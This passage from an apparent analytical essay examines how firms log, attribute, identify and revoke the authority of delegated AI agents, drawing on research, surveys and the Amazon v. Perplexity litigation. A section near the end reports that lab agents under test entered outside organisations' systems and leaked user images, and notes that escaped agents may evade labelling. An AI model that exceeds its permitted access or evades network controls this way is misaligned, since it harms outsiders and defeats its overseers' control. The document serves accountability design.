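If somebody changes entry 2, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 3. But H is public and, unlike the function in a macaroon, needs no secret key, so a person who controls the whole log can change entry 2 and recompute everything after it. To detect this, somebody else has to hold a recent hash.

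Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested how much each layer of protection adds in *Agent Flight Recorder*. They tampered with a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten different places. The chain alone exposed nine out of ten edits and deletions. It missed the change to the last entry because there was no later entry to check it against. They closed that gap by sealing the entries in batches of 100. Software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains. The firm can then prove to the supplier that the 10:20 order is in the batch by showing that entry and about seven hashes, without revealing the other 99 entries.

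Sealing the batches didn't stop a firm from keeping two versions of its log, one for the supplier and one for the auditor, each consistent in itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues caught this in every test by posting a hash for each batch to a public blockchain, at an estimated cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheaper network. A blockchain is worth the trouble mainly for parties who haven't agreed on anyone to trust. A firm and its regular supplier could name a timestamping service in their contract instead. With either method, someone who takes over the machine can still rewrite entries it hasn't yet sent out, up to 100 seconds' worth at one event a second.

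These methods show that a log hasn't changed since it was written, but a false entry can pass the same checks. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited 16 frameworks for running agents and found that in all of them, only the program that runs the agent writes the agent's record. When they made one such program write false entries into a hash-chained log, the chain passed verification every time. This is a good reason to have a gateway write the log and a different team run the gateway.

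### Putting people's names in the record

A delegation chain starts with Omar, but Omar may not be the right person to question. He asked for paper, someone else decided that agents may order without approval, and a third person runs the software. Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, proposes a certificate for each important action, with an accountability record that keeps these roles apart. For the 10:20 order, it might contain:

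> requested by: Omar | policy owner: head of finance | runtime owner: purchasing systems team | approved by: nobody, approval not required | final authority: the governance system

The certificate also describes what the agent was allowed to do, which outside account it used, and whether anyone could have undone the action. It is a better guide to whom to call than a chain of software names. But the "final authority" field is less helpful than it sounds, because Wang expects it to name the governance software that issues the certificate. A firm that wants the field to name a person has to decide which person.

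An approver's name in a log is only as reliable as its source. In a worked example from Zhao, an agent's log contains a confirmation under a user's name, taken from the agent's own chat window. The agent then emails a document to an outside address, but the server that issues permissions has no matching grant. The log proves only that the chat window registered a confirmation. If company policy requires a grant from the server, the email violated that policy even though the log names an approver.

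In Wang's test of 96 cases made from 24 templates, the scheme always chose correctly whether to allow an action, simulate it first, ask a person or block it. The cases are Wang's own and remain private, so the score is weak evidence. Wang's finding that only about half of the expected receipts arrived from the underlying software is more believable. The rest were missing because some agent platforms release their records only after the event.

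### Whether a log comes too late

One objection is that a log doesn't prevent unauthorized actions. An auditor who later learns that C spent Dana's money after Dana left may be able to return some toner, but can't recall a payment to a fraudster or restore a deleted database.

Defenders of logging reply that software can write the entry before the action. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a design in which an action can run only after the system has stored a record of the principal, the scope, the policy version and the decision. Wang's certificate also begins with a check before the action. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a program that inspects each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record of its decision. They report that Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds,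 while a language model typically takes a second or more to respond.

This is a good answer, but it makes the view less independent, because the checkpoint needs the current limits from a credential or a live graph to decide whether C may place the order. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that Aegis records the agent that made the call and its session but not the full chain of delegations above that agent, so Aegis would also need something like Mishra and Sharad's stamps. An entry written before the order shows only that C was about to place it. The firm needs another entry for the outcome, even if nothing happened, and Wang's certificates cover both cases.

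The objection still applies to platforms that release their records afterwards. Wang's certificates at least record whether an approval could have stopped the action or only became visible later.

A log of actions also doesn't show authority that nobody has used yet. On Friday the security officer can list every agent that has spent Dana's money, but that list leaves out an agent that received a share on Thursday and hasn't bought anything. The log would show that agent only if it also recorded each delegation when someone made it.

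### Actions that go around the gateway

If C signs in to the supplier's site with Dana's password, through a connection the gateway doesn't cover, the gateway doesn't log the order, not even as an unbound one. Mishra and Sharad accept this limit, and Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder doesn't guarantee completeness.

A partial remedy is to compare the log with a list of the tools each agent is supposed to use and look for missing entries. But C may have placed no orders on Wednesday because nobody needed anything. A missing entry is informative only if network rules block every route except the one through the gateway. Somebody has to be responsible for those rules and for fitting the pieces of the record together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* leaves keeping records coherent across agents and organisations to whoever operates the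 software that coordinates the agents, which in the example is Dana's firm.

Zhao proves that an auditor can't close the gap by studying the agent's own log more closely. If the agent and its operators write all the records, the log would look the same whether C placed only three proper orders or also placed a fourth and left it out of the log. The auditor can therefore never soundly conclude from the log that every order was authorised, although if the record of grants is complete, a single order without a grant shows that at least one wasn't.

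The auditor needs a record from someone other than the firm, and for purchases the supplier's invoice provides one. If the invoice lists four orders and the firm's log has three, either an agent bypassed the gateway or a person used the same account. Invoices don't show B's visits to the price lists, so to check those the firm would have to ask the supplier for its access logs.

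## Whether outsiders should be told whom an agent acts for

The supplier's invoice can expose a gap in the firm's log, but the supplier can record only what it knows about the buyer. If C places the 10:20 order through an ordinary web page, the supplier may not realise that software placed it, let alone that Omar wanted the paper. People disagree about whether the supplier has a right to know, and they mean different things by identification. A supplier might want to know whether it is dealing with software, which company runs the software, or which person or firm is buying, and a rule could give it one of these facts without the others.

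### Identifiers that lead to somebody

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue for disclosure in *IDs for AI Systems*. Without identifiers, they argue, an investigator doesn't know whom to investigate after an incident, and someone who sees a system malfunctioning can't find out who could shut it down. A Boeing 747 has an identifier that people can use to look up information about that particular plane and others of its type. They want the same for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, so that anyone dealing with it can look up the information they need. The name of a model would help the supplier very little, since thousands of other customers may run the same model as C.

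They think identifiers are most warranted for systems that can have large effects, such as by making payments or contacting people. By that test, C needs one and B, which only reads price lists, probably doesn't. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan, Wei and colleagues also propose tying an agent's actions to a person or company that can be held legally responsible for them.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) gives a reason why disclosure matters more for software than for human representatives. People usually keep a representative honest through incentives, monitoring and the threat of enforcement. All three may fail when software makes decisions that people can't interpret, at a speed and scale they can't follow. Kolt therefore wants new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible and settle who is liable for them.

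Amazon makes a commercial version of the argument. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, its lawyer Kaba (2025) told the AI company Perplexity that agents must identify themselves so that a shop can monitor them and restrict those that put customers' data at risk or make shopping worse. In *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Constantin (2026) reports that an Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

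Amazon already knows whom the agent is shopping for, because the agent works inside the customer's account. The company wants to know that software is doing the shopping, and whose software it is. The investigator in *IDs for AI Systems*, by contrast, may know that software did the damage but not whom it was acting for.

### The agent as its user's tool

Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose built-in assistant can shop for the user. In its November 2025 post *Bullying Is Not Innovation*, the company said that such an assistant has the same permissions as its user and acts only on the user's behalf. If so, the assistant need not identify itself to a website separately from its user. Perplexity is therefore defending what the token exchange standard calls impersonation.

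According to *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), a court brief by the digital rights group EFF that Mozilla and three other organisations joined, only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon. Perplexity's assistant reads the page in that browser and may send information about it to Perplexity's servers, which work out the next step. The user's password stays on the device. EFF fears that a website with the power to forbid this tool could also forbid password managers, or screen readers for people who can't see the page.

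Amazon also complains that Comet presents itself as Google Chrome. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, by an engineer who used to work at Mozilla, replies that browsers have done similar things for years. The label Chrome sends to websites mentions Mozilla and Safari, because many sites switch off features for browsers they don't recognise. Vivaldi, a small browser built on the same code as Chrome, mostly uses Chrome's label. A truthful label can get a user worse service. A shop also has its own reasons to discriminate against agents. On Amazon, for example, an agent can skip the sponsored products that sellers pay to have displayed.

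The weak point in the tool argument is the word "only". Amazon's lawyer told the appeals court that the shopping would stop without a connection to Perplexity, so the user can't be acting alone. Educated Guesswork answers that Perplexity could ship a smaller model that runs on the user's machine, and Amazon would still object. That's right, but the same post concedes that a browser's maker can update it remotely and could make it issue commands unrelated to the user's request. Traffic from Omar's computer therefore doesn't prove that Omar is directing it. Whether an agent is its user's tool depends on how it behaves, and a website can't see enough of that behavior to judge.

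### Amazon v. Perplexity

The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity began before Comet. According to Kaba, Perplexity was placing orders in November 2024 through a handful of Amazon accounts that it managed itself, which made it hard for the real customers to return goods. Perplexity agreed to stop. In August 2025, Amazon found Comet's agent in customers' accounts, asked that it identify itself, and then blocked it. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version that bypassed the block.

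Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law from 1986, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a district court barred Comet's agent from Amazon during the case, reasoning that a customer's permission could not replace Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put that order on hold before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026). According to Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung wondered at the hearing whether the user was handing Perplexity a key that it then used to enter, and said that much of the case depended on the right analogy.

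On 4 August the court threw the order out. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the reasoning. To "access" a computer under the act means to enter it, and only a person can do that. The judges wrote that the assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity's servers received screenshots from the user's machine and sent back instructions, but never communicated with Amazon directly. So the user had accessed Amazon, with the assistant's help.

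The ruling was a narrow win for Perplexity's theory. The court was deciding only whether Amazon was likely to succeed under two anti-hacking laws. Cooley notes that the court left room for a different result if an agent has more autonomy or if its maker's servers contact the website themselves. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges' disclaimer that they were not setting up a legal regime for agents. In comments on the same page, the law professor Eric Goldman points to a footnote in which the court says Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service for users. A shop may therefore be able to require identification by contract, but it would then have to enforce the term against its own customers or find another legal basis for pursuing the agent's maker.

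On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, FindLaw reports. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that data from its own servers contradicted. The evening before, Amazon had started blocking Meta's new assistant, Muse. Amazon said Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant can't see passwords, Constantin adds.

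The case is now back before the district court. According to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026), the judge dismissed part of the amended suit on 1 December but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. No court has yet finally decided whether Amazon may insist that agents identify themselves.

### Anonymous use of the internet

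A person can walk into a shop, look at the prices and leave without giving a name. EFF points out that Amazon's privacy notice tells people they can browse while signed out. If every agent had to name its principal, people could not browse anonymously through an agent as they can by hand. As more browsing moves to agents, such a requirement would come close to making everybody give a name. The US Supreme Court protected anonymous pamphlets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), partly because people with unpopular opinions may face retaliation.

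Some useful work also depends on the other side not knowing who is asking. EFF describes how journalists at ProPublica wrote software that posed as an Amazon shopper without a Prime subscription and found that the site was hiding the best deals from many customers. Researchers used automated browsers to send enquiries to Airbnb hosts and found that guests with distinctively African American names were 16 percent less likely to be accepted. EFF was arguing about criminal liability, not about whether agents should disclose whom they act for, but neither study would have worked if its software had disclosed that it was acting for ProPublica or for discrimination researchers. ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), written with the Knight First Amendment Institute, also took Perplexity's side.

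From 2007, South Korea required large websites to check the real identity of anyone who posted a comment, though the site could display a pseudonym. In 2011, hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of two popular sites run by one company. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012, finding that it had not clearly reduced illegal posts and had driven users to foreign sites. A national identification rule for agents might also drive them abroad, since they are even easier to move than commenters.

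This objection is much stronger when an agent is reading than when it is buying. Omar loses little if the supplier learns which firm ordered the paper, because the supplier needs to know where to send the invoice. The objection is also weak against a label that identifies only the company running the software. For example, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its web requests so that a site can tell where they come from, and the signature doesn't give the user's name. A site can still use the label to block the agent, which is what worries Perplexity, but that concern is separate from anonymity.

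### C's order under agency law

Courts dealt with unnamed buyers long before software existed. Agency law covers relationships in which one person acts for another, and the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's summary of the US rules, sorts purchases by what the seller knows. The table treats C as if it were a human buyer and shows who is bound by an order the firm authorised, unless the parties agree otherwise.

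| What C tells the supplier | The firm's legal position | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|
| That it is buying for the firm | Disclosed principal | The firm |
| That it is buying for a client it won't name | Unidentified principal | The firm and C |
| Nothing about a client | Undisclosed principal | The firm and C |

The principal in the table is the firm, because Dana and Omar are only its representatives. The supplier can bill the firm without knowing whose budget will pay. So even a strict duty of disclosure could require only the firm's name, and leave the firm's auditors to determine whether the agent acted for Dana or Omar.

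The law tolerates secrecy here because the seller always has somebody to sue. A human buyer who hides the client is personally liable for the purchase. C can't be, because it owns nothing and no court will order it to pay. If C hides the firm's name and the bill goes unpaid, the supplier has a claim against a firm it can't find, and it can't sue C instead. The case for disclosure is therefore stronger for software than for people, at least for goods sold on credit. A supplier that takes payment in advance has much less need to know the firm's name.

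The firm may also have to pay for orders it never authorised. Under the rule of apparent authority, a principal is bound if the seller reasonably believes the agent has authority and that belief stems from something the principal said or did. At 10:01 on Wednesday, C no longer has authority to place a 7,000-dollar order for Dana. But if the firm once told the supplier that C could spend 12,000, and hasn't corrected this, the supplier can probably hold the firm to the order. The same goes for an order placed after Dana leaves, until the supplier has reason to know the arrangement has ended. C's own claim to have authority would not be enough, because it doesn't come from the firm. Suppliers therefore have good reason to want a credential issued by the firm, and a firm that has issued one has good reason to tell them quickly when it cuts a limit.

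It is doubtful how far any of this applies to software. The Restatement's definition, which Kolt quotes, requires the principal to assent to being represented and the agent to assent to acting under the principal's control. A.I. agents can't assent in that sense, and the Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On that reading, C's order is the firm's order, as if the firm had sent it by fax. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract is not invalid merely because software made it, provided that the software's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind, which is a question for other law.

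Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, advise against applying agency law directly to software. They use it to specify which harms to prevent, and look to software engineering for ways to prevent them. Their main tool is the programming interface through which one company's software deals with another's. A supplier's interface could, for example, refuse any order without a credential from a known firm, so the supplier wouldn't have to argue about what it reasonably believed. They also mention Air Canada, which was liable after its customer service chatbot promised a passenger a price that the airline didn't want to offer. A firm can evidently be responsible for what its software tells people without anyone deciding that the software is a legal agent.

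The analogy is even weaker for sub-agents. When a human agent appoints a sub-agent, the agent is responsible to the principal for the sub-agent's conduct. A can't be responsible to Dana for C's conduct, so a person or company has to be, and agency law doesn't specify which one.

### When agents under test reached outsiders

In the summer of 2026, several organisations had a more urgent reason than any shop to ask whose agents they were dealing with. In late July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and days later it reported three more incidents. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s models gained unauthorised ‘real-world’ access during testing* reports Anthropic's announcement on 30 July that it had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that three versions of its Claude model had entered the systems of three outside organisations, which it did not name.

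Hugging Face detected the activity itself and stopped it. The organisations in Anthropic's case depended more on Anthropic to alert them. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* reports that Anthropic found those intrusions in a review prompted by the Hugging Face incident, which involved a competitor, so it could not have warned anyone before then. By 30 July it had contacted all three organisations or tried to. The Straits Times does not date the intrusions, so we can't calculate the full delay from its report.

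The number of affected parties then grew. Asianet Newsable, citing Reuters, lists 53 images from ChatGPT users that OpenAI's agents leaked online, a breach of an Australian government website, and attempts on other sites, including some US government sites. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. That figure includes misbehaviour inside the laboratories' own tests, and most of the incidents may never have affected an outsider. But about two months after OpenAI's first disclosure, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had not been as fast as it would have liked. It was still dealing with the organisations affected and working through petabytes of agents' logs, which outsiders had to wait for somebody to read.

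These incidents are better evidence for identifiers than anything in the Amazon case. A company was running the agents in a test, and there was no private user to protect, so labeling all traffic leaving the test network with the laboratory's name and an emergency contact would not have reduced anyone's privacy.

Labels might not have worked equally well in every case. Anthropic's models had internet access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that helped run the tests, so a label added automatically to outgoing traffic could have reached the organisations concerned. OpenAI had meant its agents to be isolated, and agents that get past a network's controls may also get past its labelling. The victim would learn nothing from a missing label. Identifiers are therefore less reliable for agents that escape their controls, which are the ones outsiders most need to trace.

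### A name that only a court can open

A car's number plate lets a witness report the car without learning who owns it. Cryptographers have a stronger version called a group signature, which Chaum and van Heyst introduced in 1991. Suppose a bank runs the scheme for its business customers. C's order would then work like this:

1. The firm proves its identity to the bank and receives a secret signing key for C.
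2. C signs the order. The supplier checks the signature with a public key that is the same for all the bank's customers, and learns only that one of them is behind the order.
3. If the supplier has a serious complaint, it takes the signature to a court.
4. The court orders the bank to use a separate opening key, which reveals the firm whose key made the signature.

The bank can split the opening key with another body so that neither can identify a customer alone. The firm then uses its own records to trace the order to Omar, so the supplier never needs an employee's name.

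Personhood credentials, which Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed in 2024, hide even more. They let people prove that they are real, and that an agent is working for a real person, without revealing who that person is. A website could use them to limit each person to one account, but a supplier with an unpaid bill couldn't use them to find out who owes the money, because they are designed so that nobody can trace them to a name.

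Sealed names also have problems. With a basic group signature, the supplier can't tell whether two orders came from the same customer, so it can't block a customer who cheats. The usual fix is to give each customer a lasting pseudonym, different for each supplier. The bank's list of customers is also a target for thieves, and the South Korean sites had theirs stolen. A court order takes weeks, perhaps longer if the bank is abroad, which is tolerable for a bad debt but too slow to stop an intrusion in progress. To stop an intrusion, the supplier needs the identifier to include a contact who can halt the agent at once without revealing whose it is. A bank or platform could do this for its customers, but it would have to be reachable at all hours.

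### What the law requires now

Current law imposes no general duty to name an agent's principal. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The article doesn't require the system to reveal whom it acts for. It also offers little help to a supplier whose web server takes C's order with no person involved. A narrower California law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to make a sale or influence a vote.

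The EU AI Act's logging duties for high-risk systems start to apply to AI in certain regulated products on 2 August 2028, eight months after they start for Annex III uses. Providers and deployers must then keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Authorities can demand to see the logs, but the act does not give a supplier that right.

Incident reports mostly go to governments. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. Neither law requires the developer to tell the organisation whose systems its agents entered. European data protection law requires a warning when personal data leaks, but mainly from the organisation that held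 the data, even if someone else's agent took it.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, comes closer to addressing the problem. It advises organisations to give each agent its own identity, tied to a person, department or supervising agent, and to be open with the people who use the agent. The framework is voluntary, and the identities are mainly for the organisation's own use. A firm could follow the framework fully and still send the supplier an order with no sign that software had placed it.

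### Evidence that would settle the matter

Amazon says it wants labels to protect customers, and its critics expect it to use them to keep competitors out. Researchers could test this by giving the same shopping tasks to two sets of agents that differ only in whether they carry a label, then comparing how often each shop blocks them and what prices it shows them. If shops treated labelled agents no worse than unlabelled ones, the critics' argument would be much weaker in practice. If shops blocked labelled agents even when they behaved well, requiring labels would in effect let any shop ban agents. Amazon's block on Muse doesn't show how Amazon treats labelled agents, because Amazon says Muse had no label.

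For each incident, the laboratories could publish four dates: when the agents got in, when anyone noticed, when the laboratory learned that the agents were its own, and when it told the affected organisation. If most of the delay came before the laboratory knew, a label would help, because the victim could have called the laboratory first. If most of it came afterwards, a legal deadline for giving notice would help more.

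The fear that people will lose their anonymity is harder to test in advance. A trial limited to purchases, with an intermediary keeping customers' names sealed, could at least show how many requests to unmask a customer the intermediary received, who made them, how many it granted and whether any names leaked. Low numbers over a few years would reassure some critics, but not those who expect a government to change the rules once the list of names exists.

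## Whether the record can be kept complete and current

Whichever of the four designs a firm chooses, its record has to include every agent and reflect every change. An auditor can't question an unrecorded agent, and a supplier with outdated limits will accept orders that the firm has since forbidden.

### What companies report

Most of the evidence on completeness comes from surveys. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, published the three surveys in this table. A company that sells identity or security software paid for each one and helped write the questions, and the association's analysts interpreted the answers.

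| Sponsor | Responses | Asked | Published | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strata | 285 | Sept.–Oct. 2025 | 5 Feb. 2026 | 21% keep a real-time register of agents; 28% can reliably trace agents' actions to a human or system in all environments |
| Aembit | 228 | Jan. 2026 | 24 March 2026 | 68% can't clearly tell agents' activity from people's |
| Token Security | 418 | Jan. 2026 | 21 April 2026 | 82% found unknown agents in the past year; 68% are highly confident in their visibility |

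Beyond the 21 percent, another 32 percent keep records that lag behind events, 32 percent planned to build a register within a year, 8 percent have none and 9 percent are unsure, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). While 46 percent can trace actions in some environments, 28 percent can do so everywhere. Even those 28 percent may trace actions only to "a human or system", so fewer may be able to name the person.

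Two sources word the Aembit figure differently. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68 percent "can't clearly distinguish" AI agents from humans, but Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) reports that the same 68 percent can't do so "very clearly". If the survey question said "very clearly", the 68 percent include people who can tell agents from humans fairly well.

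In the Token Security survey, 82 percent of respondents had discovered unknown agents and 68 percent reported high confidence, so at least half must have reported both. These answers can be consistent, although the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) treats them as a contradiction. A firm that searches hard will find agents it didn't know about, and may then have good reason to feel confident. The 18 percent with no discoveries could include some of the worst-informed firms, since a firm that never searches will find none.

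Confidence in a firm's controls is still a poor guide to whether they work. IDM's *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents* describes a survey of 750 business leaders for the software company AvePoint. Among those "very confident" that they could prevent unauthorised AI access to data, 72 percent had had such an incident within a year, as had 62 percent of those "extremely confident".

People can report whether they have a register and whether they have ever found an agent they didn't know about, but not how many agents they have failed to notice, which one would need to know to judge whether the register is complete.

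### What the measured inventories count

Some companies have counted software directly instead of asking people. Snyk, a security company, scanned about 1.39 million code repositories from more than 3,000 customer accounts. Its announcement, *Enterprises Are Blind to Two-Thirds of Their Own AI Attack Surface* (2026), says most security teams can see about a third of their AI. Snyk got this figure by comparing the number of AI models with the number of all AI components, including datasets and agent frameworks, so it doesn't measure how many of the agents in use are on a register.

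Other counts cover MCP servers, programs that connect agents to tools and data through the Model Context Protocol standard. Snyk's *Inside the Agentic Development Supply Chain* reports live connections to these servers, outside existing security controls, in just over half of nearly 10,000 developers' environments. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports that Salt Labs found MCP-related software in 22 percent of its customers' environments in August, up from 16.7 percent in January. In a Salt Labs survey of more than 380 professionals, only 12.5 percent could consistently trace an agent's complete path from instruction to outcome. The counts are better evidence of the spread of agent software than the surveys are, but they cover only what each vendor's tools can detect at its own customers.

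Microsoft has one of the largest known inventories of AI agents. Its staff run hundreds of thousands of them, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026). A central registry automatically collects each agent's owner, origin and status from the platforms it supports, and flags agents that are unused, duplicated or without an owner. Microsoft is still checking the inventory and resolving discrepancies with its product teams. Even a perfect list of agents on supported platforms wouldn't show how many run elsewhere.

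### Where unregistered agents come from

Few of these agents were hidden deliberately. In the Token Security survey, firms most often found them among internal scripts and automations (51 percent), on AI platforms that let staff build assistants and plugins (47 percent), in online services with built-in automation (40 percent) and in developers' own workflows (40 percent). An employee who switches on a new feature in a program the firm already uses may not realise that it is an agent. Staff may also be breaking no rule, since 78 percent of organisations in a separate survey, the Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026), lacked policies for creating AI identities.

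Agents can also create unapproved tools themselves. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, model how quickly these could accumulate:

X(next month) = (1 − δ + σφ) · X + ρA

A firm has X unapproved tools and retires a share δ of them each month. It has A employees who use unapproved agents, and each employee creates ρ tools a month. A share φ of the tools are agents or call a model, and each of those creates σ more tools a month. If σφ is greater than δ, the total grows exponentially however few employees take part. If σφ is smaller, the total levels off. Nobody has measured σ, so this growth model can't predict which will happen at a given firm. It does show why finding agents matters, since a firm can't deliberately retire a tool it hasn't found.

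### How organisations search for them

*AI Trust OS* (2026) describes a design in which software checks the register against the traces that AI systems send to monitoring services, and adds an entry for any system that is missing. This works well when a team has set up monitoring but forgotten to register its system. It won't find a home-made script that sends no traces.

Another approach is to scan employees' computers. In May, Microsoft (2026) announced that its security and device-management tools would find agents on Windows machines, starting with one called OpenClaw, and list them in its registry. Scanning for known products is fairly easy, but a home-made agent has no product name to scan for.

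Rules that look for behaviour instead, such as staying connected to a remote service and running commands, can also flag ordinary developer tools. Canale and Soulis tested two such rules on nine harmless workloads, and each rule flagged four of them. Three of those four were copies of agents that contacted an ordinary service instead of an AI model. Their own detector, which also checks which service a program contacts, flagged none of the nine and found all 12 planted agents in most of its runs. They acknowledge that the perfect score overstates its accuracy, because they had used some of the same cases to correct the detector and scanned seconds after each agent started.

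The detector couldn't detect an agent that ran for five seconds and finished before the scan, one inside a Linux virtual machine on the same computer, or one that reached its model through an unlisted relay. It found an agent that connected only intermittently in 15 of 40 scans at random moments. If each hourly scan independently had the same chance of finding such an agent, five scans would all miss it about 10 percent of the time, provided that it kept running. Repeated scans are therefore likely to find long-lived agents of this kind eventually. However, some AI providers share network addresses with other websites, and the detector can recognise a connection to these providers only for the first few minutes. An hourly scan will usually miss an agent that keeps such a connection open.

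A successful scan identifies a program, a computer and a user, but somebody still has to ask whose money the program may spend.

### Agents whose owner has left

Suppose Dana wrote a small agent that reorders toner every month. It runs on a shared server and uses a permanent key from the supplier's site. On Friday an administrator closes Dana's login, but the agent keeps buying toner because the supplier issued the key to the firm and doesn't check it against the staff directory.

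Such keys are common. In the Strata survey, 44 percent of organisations used or planned to use permanent keys for agents. In the Aembit survey, 43 percent relied on shared accounts, which are awkward to close because other programs stop working too. Another 31 percent let agents use a person's identity, and closing that person's account stops the agent. According to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), only 36 percent gave agents their own identity, and 15 percent were unsure who is responsible when an agent does something unintended.

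Departure procedures cover people, so someone has to remember the agents separately. Only 21 percent of firms in the Token Security survey had a formal process for retiring agents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that an agent nobody formally enrolled is unlikely to be formally retired.

Microsoft lets administrators list agents whose creators have left and reassign them. But the purchasing department still has to decide separately whether the toner agent may spend money, and the safest default is to suspend the agent until the department decides.

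### How long access lasts after a withdrawal

Even when the firm knows about an agent, withdrawing its authority takes time. Suppose the firm ends Dana's delegation at 17:00 on Friday, just after C has exchanged its old token for a new one. Tokens last 15 minutes, and the server that issues them doesn't check whether the delegation still exists. C exchanges its token again just before 17:15 and once more just before 17:30. If each new token lasts a full 15 minutes, these three exchanges extend C's access until about 17:45. If a new token can't expire later than the one it replaces, access ends at 17:15.

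At one order every two seconds, the difference is large:

```
fresh term each time:   3 × 15 min = 45 min = 2,700 s  →  1,350 orders
no longer than parent:      15 min          =   900 s  →    450 orders
```

If each exchange gives the new token a fresh term and exchanges are unlimited, access can continue indefinitely. The firm can prevent this by having each token expire no later than its parent, or by having the server check the delegation at every exchange. The supplier's running total also stops orders at Dana's spending limit, however many tokens C obtains, but no such total limits the reading of price lists.

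Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, generalises the arithmetic. The number of actions after a withdrawal is the agent's speed multiplied by the time it takes the withdrawal to reach it. Parakhin, who works at the identity company Okta, simulated an agent that takes 100 actions per "tick", the simulator's unit of time:

| How the agent loses access | Actions after withdrawal |
|---|---|
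| Token expires after 60 ticks | 6,000 |
| Agent checks every 23 ticks | 2,400 |
| Signal arrives after 5 ticks | 500 |
| Token allows 50 uses | 50 |

These results follow almost entirely from the settings, but they show why a delay that is harmless with a human user can be serious with an agent. Of the four, only a limit on uses doesn't depend on speed. With a 50-use token, C could place at most 50 orders after the withdrawal, in 100 seconds. This limit requires a trip to the server after every 50 actions.

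The limit applies to each token separately, so 10,000 sub-agents with 50 uses each could still take 500,000 actions. Parakhin notes that a hijacked agent could also devote its remaining uses to the most harmful actions available. For payments, a token that allows one specific order is much safer.

### Revocation signals and online checks

A firm can shorten the delay by telling suppliers about a withdrawal as soon as it happens. The Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID Foundation standard, defines signed messages for this. The sender can push each message to the receiver, or the receiver can poll for new ones.

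It is easy to declare success too early. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the process into six stages:

1. The issuer records the withdrawal.
2. The sender queues a signed message.
3. The receiver acknowledges it.
4. The receiver verifies and stores it.
5. Every gateway that could accept the old authority starts to refuse it.
6. No forbidden action takes effect during a set period.

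In one experiment, researchers built a system with two receivers, each responsible for four gateways, and cut the connection between one receiver and its gateways. The identity server recorded the revocation message as delivered and the receiver stored it, but the four gateways never got it. Of 225 test calls, 112 went to those gateways, and all of them went through and created a file or a database record. The same thing happened in all 30 rounds, and in 30 more on a second set of machines. The researchers chose the fault and how to divide the calls between the gateways, so the result isn't an estimate of how often revocation fails in practice.

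The same test was also run with a working AI agent. When the withdrawal of the agent's authority reached the gateways, they refused all 31 calls it made afterward across 20 runs. When the connection was cut, so that the withdrawal did not reach the gateways, all 344 of the agent's calls went through, and 145 of them changed files or data.

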